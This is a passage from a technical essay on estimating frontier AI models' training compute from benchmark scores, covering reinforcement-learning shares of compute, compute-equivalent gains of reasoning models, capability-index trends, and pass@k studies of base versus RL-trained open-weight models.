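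Epoch AI's essay on GPT-5 claims that, with the new techniques, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. This looks incompatible with Ord's rates, by which a developer would have to multiply RL compute by 27 to match a tripling of pretraining compute. Much of the difference probably comes from T, because a developer who does more RL usually lets the model write longer answers too. Epoch AI credits the combined gain to post-training, while Ord tries to separate the two effects. An outsider who sees only the final score would also find them hard to separate.

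### RL's share of training compute

RL could be an efficient use of compute at these rates because it started from almost none. In Ord's illustration, o1's RL brought total training compute to 1.01 times the pretraining figure, and o3's tenfold increase in RL compute brought it to 1.1 times. A one-time increase of about 9% in training compute would then have given OpenAI a gain that would otherwise need three times as many tokens in every answer.

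The actual figures for o1 and o3 are unknown, since OpenAI published only the ratio between them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on the RL stage, and that $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working to raise this to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. Other developers have disclosed enough for a rough history:

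| Model | Released | Post-training compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% | DeepSeek's GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 20% (RL only) | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 2025 | under 1% (RL only) | Epoch AI, from Nvidia's GPU-hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 2025 | under 0.01% (RL only) | Epoch AI, from Microsoft's training details |
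| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 100% (RL only) | Ord's reading of xAI's chart |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | over 100% | Cursor's statement |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | about 570% | Cursor's statement |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for training the model to handle longer documents and 5,000 for post-training. Such a small share for post-training was common at the time.

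The jump in RL compute came in 2025. xAI said it used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, the journalist Stephanie Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. The company described RL on its 200,000-GPU cluster as running "at pretraining scale", and a chart in its launch video has bars of about equal size for pretraining and RL. In November 2025, Ord doubted that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had quite reached that point, but he thought they were probably close.

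Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it scaled RL 20-fold on an unchanged pretrained model and spent more compute on post-training than had gone into pretraining that model. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and says that 85% of the compute went into additional training and RL. If the other 15% is Moonshot's pretraining, Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot did. Cursor's share may include further pretraining on code, as it did for Composer 2, so 5.7 is an upper limit for RL alone. Cursor builds its models for coding, and a company with a general-purpose model may divide its compute differently.

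OpenAI may have gone through the same change without altering P. The research firm SemiAnalysis claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base, so that 18 months of gains came from post-training and RL alone. If the claim is correct, a model that solved 12% of AIME problems and one that solved 88% share a pretraining run, and no curve that estimates pretraining compute from score could fit both.

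### What a reported total includes

The percentages in the table are based on different units. DeepSeek counted GPU-hours, Epoch AI counted FLOP, and Cursor referred only to "compute". The choice of unit makes a large difference for RL because one RL step consists of several kinds of work.

Generating the attempts takes only forward passes, which use about two operations per active parameter per token. Grading them against known answers takes almost no compute, and running a program's tests mostly uses ordinary processors, but a learned scoring model requires its own forward passes. The update takes six operations per parameter per token, the same as pretraining. If the developer trains once on every attempt, generation and the update together take eight operations per parameter per token, a quarter of them for generation. Generation's share rises if the developer discards some attempts instead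 of training on them.

Epoch AI's estimate of the RL compute for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning counts only the 6 FLOP per parameter per token used in the training passes and leaves out generation. Microsoft ran 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts per problem. At about 10,000 tokens per attempt, a length Epoch AI read off a graph, that makes 460 million tokens. Multiplying by 6 and by 14 billion parameters gives about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and adding generation brings it to about 5 × 10¹⁹. The difference is negligible in a model that spent a tiny share of its training compute on RL. In a model that spent 85% on RL, leaving out generation would understate the total by about a fifth.

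Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires further assumptions. Nvidia spent 140,000 H100-hours on RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and Epoch AI converted this to about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation. But Nvidia generated the attempts in 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs twice as fast. If all the hours had been 8-bit, the same utilisation would give about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

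RL also tends to keep chips less busy. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% utilisation for pretraining and 5 to 20% for RL. Their appendix uses a still lower range for RL. At the midpoints of the two main ranges, a developer that gave both stages equal chip-hours would perform half as many FLOP in RL. xAI's "pretraining scale" could therefore refer to chips or hours rather than FLOP.

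A model's compute total leaves out some of the compute used to develop it. Denain and Wu define a final training run as the pretraining and post-training of the released model, which excludes experiments, synthetic data generation and models the company never released. By this definition, final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. Epoch AI suggests that RL may widen the gap between final-run and total compute if developers have to run many parallel experiments to find out which problems and reward rules work.

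RL compute can also enter a model through its training data. The only 5,000 hours reported for DeepSeek-V3's post-training include a stage that distilled reasoning ability from DeepSeek's R1 series, but not the RL used to train the R1 models. Nvidia fine-tuned Llama-Nemotron on text generated by R1, and Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on text from OpenAI's o3-mini, in both cases before RL began. Both models therefore score well with very little RL of their own. In the equation, the developer's R is small and the teacher's R raises A. Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the larger one.

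### How far longer answers and more RL can go

Gains from answer-time compute eventually level off. Ord notes that some combinations of model, method and benchmark stop improving below 80%, and others climb more slowly than AIME scores do. Epoch AI gives the example of long software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Earlier models could not solve many of these tasks with any amount of answer-time compute. RL brought some of them within reach, largely by teaching models to work productively for longer. A plateau is useful to testers because, once a score stops rising with a larger answer-time budget, T no longer affects it and the remaining differences between models come from P, R and A.

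Developers are also losing the ability to scale up RL with little effect on total compute. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. For a model with Composer 2.5's proportions, the same increase would multiply the total by about 8.7 if the 85% were all RL. Ord estimates that developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold by November 2025 while at most doubling total training cost, and that the next millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. He calculates that, for a model on the scale of Grok 4, this would take five new data centres the size of the existing one for every GPU in it, and five years of the world's electricity.

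Epoch AI similarly concluded that RL compute could not keep growing at its 2025 pace for long. RL compute at the frontier was growing about tenfold every few months, against about fourfold a year for training compute as a whole, and it must slow to the overall rate when RL becomes a large part of the total. In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the faster growth could not last much more than another year. A shortage of suitable problems and training environments could slow it sooner. Cursor's plans are consistent with this. It put 85% of Composer 2.5's compute into further training on another developer's base model, and is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

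A ceiling on R would make scores somewhat more informative again. Write R as a multiple ρ of pretraining compute, so that R = ρP, and the formula for P becomes

log₁₀P = (s − s₀ − r·log₁₀ρ − t·log₁₀T − p·log₁₀A) / (p + r).

If ρ could be anywhere from a ten-thousandth (Phi-4-reasoning) to six (Composer 2.5), not knowing it leaves P uncertain by a factor of about 16 at Ord's rates. If ρ is between a third and six for all leading developers, the factor falls to about 2, well within the error of Epoch AI's old score-based method. A developer that distils from a stronger model could still fall far outside that range. These estimates take T and A as known and use slopes from a single mathematics competition.

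## Comparing reasoning models with their predecessors

Outsiders rarely see training curves like the ones Ord read from OpenAI's charts, but they can compare a reasoning model with the ordinary model its developer probably started from. Epoch AI did this in 2025 for models from OpenAI and Anthropic and expressed each difference as a compute-equivalent gain.

### How Epoch AI computed the gain

Epoch AI fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve as in its score-based compute estimates, but only to models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series. It then paired a reasoning model with its likely predecessor, such as o1 with GPT-4o. It found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divided that by the predecessor's training compute.

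On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored like a GPT model pretrained with about 9 times GPT-4o's compute. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute at between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the equivalent for o1's score between 9 × 10²⁵ and 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But o1 probably took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o, so an estimate based on its score and the trend for GPT models would be at least seven times too high.

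Epoch AI repeated the calculation for o1-preview, for o1 at two effort settings and for o3, adding MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME. It found broadly similar gains for Anthropic's Claude models. The estimates range from 1 to 100, with a central value near 10, and vary partly by benchmark. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The GPT models gained more on the mock AIME than on MATH Level 5, while the Claude models gained more on MATH Level 5, so a correction factor estimated from one company's models may not fit another's, even on mathematics tests.

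Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", so Epoch AI could estimate how much of its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from training and how much from longer answers. The gain without extended thinking gives the effect of training, and dividing the gain with extended thinking by the gain without it gives the effect of thinking longer. The two effects were roughly equal. Because they multiply, a tenfold total gain would split into a factor of about 3.2 for each. Epoch AI's score-based compute estimates were already off by up to a factor of 5, so a 3.2-fold error would be hard to notice, while a tenfold error would stand out. Testing with extended thinking switched off would therefore remove much of the distortion, at least for this model.

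Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain that Epoch AI attributes to training comes from longer answers. Extended thinking multiplies the output by another 10 to 20, and larger token budgets tended to bring larger gains.

### Guessing the predecessor

The calculation depends on pairing each reasoning model with the right predecessor, and for closed models Epoch AI had to guess. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an "upgraded version" of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI took this to mean the same model with some reasoning training, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The pairing of o3 with GPT-4o is even less certain. Epoch AI thought o3 might well have started from GPT-4.1, a later model, while SemiAnalysis claims it started from GPT-4o.

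The Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates models across many benchmarks using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, can show how much this guess matters. Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-4o scores 129.4, GPT-4.1 scores 137.5 and o3 scores 147.1. This puts o3 17.7 points above GPT-4o but 9.6 points above GPT-4.1.

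To turn index points into compute, one needs to know how the index rises with training compute when the training recipe stays the same. The *Rosetta Stone* paper measured this in three families of Meta's Llama models by fitting

C = k × ln(F) + b,

where C is capability on the paper's own scale, F is training compute and b captures the quality of the algorithms. The average k was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the index, so 0.39 units is about 9 index points. The three families individually give between 7 and 11 points. A difference of Δ index points then corresponds to a gain of roughly 10^(Δ/9.2).

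| Reasoning model | Assumed predecessor | Difference in index points | Compute-equivalent gain | Gain with the steepest and flattest Llama slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | GPT-4o (November 2024) | 13.3 | 28 | 16 to 105 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 7.5 | 7 | 5 to 14 |
| o3 | GPT-4o (November 2024) | 17.7 | 84 | 41 to 490 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 | 9.5 | 11 | 7 to 28 |

The gain for o3 falls by a factor of nearly eight if its predecessor is taken to be GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The gain for o1 is three times what Epoch AI found on GPQA Diamond, but still within Epoch AI's range of 1 to 100. These figures are rough because they rely on slopes from Llama models for models from other companies, and because the index scores are uncertain. For example, the 90% interval for GPT-4o's score runs from 125 to 131.

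Later models in a family usually have better data and algorithms as well as more compute, but the fitted curve attributes the whole improvement to compute. That makes the curve too steep, so it underestimates the extra compute needed to match the reasoning model's score. Epoch AI warns that its method may underestimate the gain for this reason. The *Rosetta Stone* paper gives an idea of the size of the effect. Fitting all models together instead of one family at a time raised k from 0.168 to 0.22, which would lower o1's gain in the table from 28 to 13.

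The Claude comparison may also be circular, because Epoch AI had estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compute from benchmark scores and may have used that estimate to fit the curve. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranges from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is too wide to confirm that the two models share a pretraining run.

Epoch AI had too few models with known compute to fit curves for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok, and no compute estimates for Gemini. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early R1 model, so V3 is not a clean baseline even though its weights are open. Very large gains are also hypothetical, because not enough text exists for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's. A gain of several hundred therefore corresponds to a model that nobody could train by pretraining alone.

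### Gains by type of benchmark

Epoch AI also looked for benchmarks on which reasoning does not help. For every benchmark in its collection with scores for pairs of a reasoning model and its predecessor, it compared the average score of the reasoning models with that of their predecessors. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points.

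Reasoning models show little gain over their predecessors on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and on Lech Mazur's creative writing test, which scores short stories. OpenAI reportedly found something similar when it compared o1-preview with GPT-4o on personal writing and editing. According to Epoch AI, this is because reinforcement learning works best when a rule can check the answer, as in mathematics, and it is much harder to write a rule that rewards an engaging story. GeoBench may depend more on how well a model processes images, and developers have probably put less effort into it than into mathematics.

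One exception is the Visual Physics Comprehension Test, which also uses images but on which reasoning models do notably better. Another is AidanBench, which asks for many creative answers to open-ended questions. There, o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a much larger model with a reputation for good writing. Checkable answers don't guarantee a gain either. WeirdML V2 scores machine-learning code automatically, yet Epoch AI found no speed-up in progress on it after reasoning models arrived. Models get only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their RL on tasks of that kind. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

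The tasks a developer chooses to train on therefore seem to matter, as well as whether answers can be checked. The *Rosetta Stone* paper sorted benchmarks by whether any leading developer had publicly reported a score on them. GeoBench, the writing test and WeirdML are in the unreported group, but so is the physics test. The paper then used each group separately to estimate every model's capability. Models did better on the reported benchmarks by 0.12 units, or about 3 index points, a difference that could easily be chance. Tuning to well-known benchmarks is therefore unlikely to account for most of o1's 13-point lead over GPT-4o.

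Benchmarks where reasoning adds nothing can be used to estimate pretraining compute only if pretraining compute still raises their scores and little else does. GeoBench is a poor candidate. Google's Gemini models score higher on it than their index scores predict and several Claude models score lower, probably because Google puts more work into images. The list of unaffected benchmarks may also shrink, since OpenAI developed training techniques for the International Mathematical Olympiad that are meant to work on tasks that are hard to check, and Epoch AI expects the benefits of reasoning to spread.

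### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 can also be compared, although GPT-5 is a smaller model with more post-training rather than a reasoning version of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times more than the one before. GPT-5 still scores higher on the index, at 150.0 against 137.6 for GPT-4.5.

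Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining had it followed the old pattern. The index gives a similar figure. By the Llama slopes, GPT-5's 12.4-point lead over GPT-4.5 corresponds to 22 times more compute, with a range from 13 to 76. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put GPT-5 at about 1.4 × 10²⁷. A capability check would therefore have supported a claim by OpenAI that it trained GPT-5 with 10²⁷ FLOP.

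According to Epoch AI, a larger model takes more time and compute to run through RL tasks, and giving GPT-4.5 the same post-training would have required more experiments and more training data than OpenAI had. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was also short of time because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5's compute saving applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

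Other comparisons between companies and years show a similar mismatch between training compute and performance. Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5 and used about five times as much training compute, according to the *Rosetta Stone* paper, but performed about the same. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times its training compute. Tripling compute is worth about 4 index points at the Llama slope, and o3 scores 21 points above the original GPT-4. About four-fifths of that improvement must have come from something else, such as better algorithms, RL or longer answers.

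Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to scale up post-training. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 were at the top of the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That ranking can't confirm the prediction, because GPT-5 also topped the index on release despite using less compute than GPT-4.5.

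### The index over time

Progress on the index sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the non-reasoning models that led the index when they were released, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the leading reasoning models from o1-mini onwards. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. The reasoning line was already about 5 points higher in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini.

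In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether this is a real break or a smooth acceleration. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later models. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the index, METR's measure of the length of software tasks a model can complete, and a combined mathematics score, but not on WeirdML V2. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't determine the exact current rate of progress.

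The date of the change is less certain than its size. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the break in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, with progress rising from about 8 to 15 points a year. The *Rosetta Stone* paper also found a break that spring, but its method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of tests on artificial data that had none. The early date may be partly an artefact, because a fitted line that can bend but not jump has to start bending early to reach o1's level by late 2024.

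Even a precise date for a break in the trend would not show that RL caused it. Epoch AI points out that developers increased RL, began to use long hidden reasoning and spent more compute per answer within the same few months. All three change a model's score with little extra pretraining compute, so separating their effects matters less for checking capability than for explaining progress. If compute alone accounted for the gain of 14 points a year, the Llama slope would imply that the training compute of the leading models grew 33-fold every year. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, and the best-scoring models have often come from smaller runs.

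The faster pace continued into late 2026. The line for reasoning models reaches about 168 when extended to mid-November, and 90% of the time the next leading model should score between 165 and 175. Epoch AI's page *GPT-5.2* lists 173 as the best score on the index. Part of the rise may be a change of scale, because Epoch AI adopted a new statistical model for the index on 4 November. GPT-5.2's own score on that page is 155, up from 153.3 in September. Epoch AI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 on tasks from its own staff's work, and neither met the standard it expects of an employee.

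## Open-weight models tested before and after reinforcement learning

For closed models, Epoch AI had to guess which base model a reasoning model came from. A developer removes that uncertainty when it publishes the weights of both a base model and the model it made from that base. The two checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) have the same architecture, parameter count and pretraining, so any gain in the later checkpoint's score must come from post-training or from the longer answers that post-training teaches it to write. Outsiders can also run both checkpoints with the same prompts and token limits.

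### Scores and compute for published pairs

DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero are the cleanest pair from a large developer, because DeepSeek used only RL to turn the first into the second. Olmo 3 Think is less clean because it was fine-tuned before RL. Alibaba released base models for its Qwen2.5 series, and Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one of them with RL under controlled conditions in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Qwen 3 32B has no such pair because Alibaba has not released its base version. The most recent checkpoint in the table is an updated base version of K2-V2, the LLM360 project's fully open 70-billion-parameter model, uploaded in January 2026.

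| Before → after | Training added | Benchmark | Before | After | Gain (points) | Post-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base → R1-Zero | RL only | AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 77.9% | 62 | 101,000 H800-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) → R1 | RL and fine-tuning | AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% | 41 | 147,000 H800-hours, including R1-Zero |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) → R1 | RL and fine-tuning | GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 71.5% | 12 | as above |
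| Olmo 3 Base 32B → Olmo 3.1 Think | Fine-tuning, preference tuning, RL | MATH | 43.8% | 96.2% | 52 | over 113,000 H100-hours for RL |
| K2-V2 70B base → K2-V2 Instruct | Post-training | MATH | 50.2% | 94.5% | 44 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B → same model after RL | RL only | MATH-500 | 34.5% | 74.4% | 40 | under 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Qwen2.5 32B (chat) → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation from R1 | AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 70.3% | 55 | about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
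| Qwen2.5 32B (chat) → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation from R1 | GPQA | 44.6% | 61.8% | 17 | as above |

The rows that start from a chat model compare two models trained from the same base model, since DeepSeek made both V3 and R1 from V3-Base, and made the distilled Qwen model from the base version of Qwen2.5 32B. The measured gain depends heavily on the starting model. On AIME 2024, R1 scores 64 points above V3-Base but only 41 points above the V3 chat model, which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on reasoning distilled from an early R1 model.

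R1-Zero's RL took 101,000 GPU hours, about 4% of the number DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Epoch AI had estimated the share at 20% in January 2025, before DeepSeek disclosed how many attempts it generated per training step. It assumed 65,536, as in an earlier DeepSeek project, but the *DeepSeek-R1* paper gives 512. With 512 attempts and Epoch AI's average of 4,000 tokens per attempt, the RL comes to only about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of pretraining. The share is larger in hours than in FLOP, probably because RL uses much less of the chips' capacity.

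For Olmo 3.1 Think, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best RL run for 21 days on 224 chips. Excluding the first five days of RL, this took 113,000 chip-hours, about 11% of the chip-hours used to train the base model. The figure for Qwen2.5-7B is an upper limit based on 150 steps of 1,024 answers, each at most 8,192 tokens long. In every pair in the table, RL used far less compute than pretraining, unlike in Grok 4 and Composer 2.5.

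Gains from the same training also vary by benchmark. From V3 to R1, the score rose by 41 points on AIME 2024, 12 on GPQA Diamond, 7 on MATH-500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH) and 2 on MMLU. This is partly because V3 had less room to improve on some benchmarks (it already scored 90.2% on MATH-500) and partly because the problems differ in difficulty. During R1-Zero's training, accuracy on the hardest MATH problems rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on easier problems reached 90 to 95% early and stayed there.

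Part of a base model's gain comes from ordinary post-training rather than reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues tested several families on MATH as base models and after post-training. Among models that do not write long reasoning, Gemma 2 27B gained 13 points, OLMo 2 32B 18, Apertus 70B 19 and Qwen2.5 32B 24. Ordinary post-training would therefore have added perhaps 20 of Olmo 3's 52 points. Gemma 3 27B is hard to classify because it gained 40 points on MATH, almost as many as K2-V2, but solves only 29% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with K2-V2's 78%.

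A developer's product choices also affect benchmark scores. After R1-Zero, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable reasoning examples. The resulting checkpoint scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, 19 points below R1-Zero, and needed more RL to recover. The final model, R1, scored 4 points below R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond despite going through more stages of training.

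### Whether RL adds ability or makes it easier to sample

If RL raises a base model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 80%, the average score on that problem rises by 79 points. The gain is in reliability, because the base model could already produce a correct solution. Yue and colleagues designed their study to distinguish such gains from new ability. They had each model answer every problem up to 1,024 times and counted a problem as solved if any of k answers was correct. This measure is called pass@k, and an ordinary benchmark score is pass@1.

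Taking only k answers per problem would give a noisy result, so they sampled a larger number n and counted the correct ones, c. The chance that a random group of k contains at least one correct answer is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four answers of which one is right, pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is 50%.

The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with images, and used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. For their own training runs on Qwen2.5-7B, Yue and colleagues used part of Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and held out 821 problems for testing.

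| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 RL steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 RL steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 RL steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

With one attempt, RL more than doubled the scores on both benchmarks. With 256 attempts, the base model did about as well as the trained one, and it pulled ahead of the trained model as RL continued. On a set of university-level science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model beat its RL-trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that the RL version could solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows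 the range of problems it can solve.

At high k, a model can reach correct answers by lucky guessing. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include it about 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that the base model could sometimes get right without any reasoning, which left 18 of 30, and found the same trend. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of these problems, and the base model had at least one valid solution for five of six. The pattern was the same on programming tasks, where guessing the right program is nearly impossible. Their check on whether the base model would have written the RL model's solutions is weaker, because it used 16 answers to each of only two problems.

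Several replies support part of the result. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared six pairs of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The RL versions could still solve 93 to 99% of the problems their base models could solve, but even the 14-billion-parameter models lost more problems than they gained. One test used ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an unusually long RL run. On a counting task, ProRL solved 28% of questions in one attempt and its base solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base reached 40% and ProRL 30%. On AIME 2024, the base needed 8,192 attempts per problem to show its lead of 93.3% to 83.3%. With that many attempts at problems with numerical answers, a model could easily get some right by guessing.

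Other replies found problems that only the RL-trained model could solve. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained an image-reading model to navigate mazes. On mazes needing at least five steps and two turns, the base model never succeeded in 512 attempts, while the trained model solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes. *Beyond Pass@1* (2025) found that ordinary RL raised AIME scores at every k up to 1,024, though the starting model still overtook the RL-trained one on MATH-500 at large k.

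The most direct objection is to pass@256 as a measure. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), continued training makes a model's answers less varied, which lowers pass@256 whether or not the model has learned anything new. The paper tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable while others stopped being solvable, so the total hid the gains. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks, while training on problems it often solved could lower the score. The decline that Yue and colleagues measured may therefore come partly from continuing to train on easy problems.

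The evidence so far suggests that a modest amount of RL on mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, mostly makes a model more reliable. RL has produced new abilities on tasks that pretraining barely covers, such as mazes, or when developers chose the training problems carefully. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would eventually give a model abilities its base model lacks, and the models in these studies are too small and too lightly trained to settle the question.

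### What each answer means for estimating compute

If RL mainly improves reliability, a model's score with many attempts per question should still reflect its pretraining. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each of six RL algorithms. On held-out Omni-MATH problems, pass@1 (the chance of solving a problem in one attempt) rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%. Pass@256 barely changed, at 69.1% for the base model and between 67.0% and 69.7% after RL.

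Such a check would need a new calibration curve, because Epoch AI fitted its curves to ordinary scores. Some popular benchmarks would also be unsuitable. GPQA has four options per question, so 256 attempts would find the right one almost regardless of ability. Scores on MATH-500 are close to the ceiling, at 96%. Programming problems with thorough tests would work better, although generating 256 long answers per question with a reasoning model would be expensive.

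The reliability results also mean that much more RL could raise scores a lot further without adding any new ability. On Omni-MATH, 150 steps of RL gained 15 of the 59 points between the base model's pass@1 and its pass@256. The uplift measured on a lightly trained pair may therefore greatly understate the uplift in a heavily trained model.

If RL adds new ability, scores at 256 attempts also rise with RL compute, and no amount of sampling recovers the base model's level. This probably matters most for the models regulators care about, since their developers now spend far more on RL than anyone spent on the pairs in the table. An outsider would then have to measure the uplift from RL on comparable pairs and subtract it.

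### Other reasons the scores differ

The way testers prompt a base model can by itself change the apparent uplift from RL. Base models often format answers badly unless the prompt includes worked examples. Yue and colleagues left such examples out so that both checkpoints saw the same prompt, and measured 34.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500. Ettinger and colleagues measured 45.9% for the same base model on MATH. The problems may differ, but if prompting caused the whole 11-point gap, the uplift from RL would shrink from 40 points to 29. Ettinger and colleagues also tested Seed 36B, which had the highest average of twelve base models on multiple-choice science questions but the lowest score on MATH, at 8.7%. A mismatch with the prompt format seems a likelier cause than an inability to do mathematics.

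Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined how developers report RL gains. Some average over 32 or 64 answers per problem, others report a single sample, and many give the base model fewer attempts than the trained one. When Tu and colleagues reran two published models on AIME 2024 under standard settings, the results differed from the reported scores by 7.9 and 6.1 points. They also found that models attempt more questions after reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 factual questions unanswered and R1 left 81, so part of a gain can come from guessing on questions the earlier model skipped.

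Pretraining data also affects the measured uplift from RL, though less visibly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic data in V3-Base's pretraining, but many of the web pages it collected contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included reasoning traces in Olmo 3's midtraining. Both base models had therefore seen examples of what RL would later reward, and the same RL would probably have improved a 2022 base model less. Part of the measured uplift comes from the pretraining data, so a developer with different data may not get the same uplift.

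Benchmark questions can also leak into the training text. DeepSeek deleted any passage that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question or its solution, and removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. It admits that this filter can't catch paraphrases, so benchmarks from before 2024 may still have leaked. Subtracting one checkpoint's score from the other's would largely cancel the effect of a leak if both had memorised the same answers, but not if RL made the model better at retrieving them.

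Leaked questions probably account for little of R1's gain over V3. The 2024 Chinese national mathematics olympiad took place after the July 2024 cutoff of V3-Base's training data, and R1 scored 78.8% on it, compared with 43.2% for V3. That 36-point gain is close to the 41-point gain on AIME 2024.

### Distillation as a cheap source of capability

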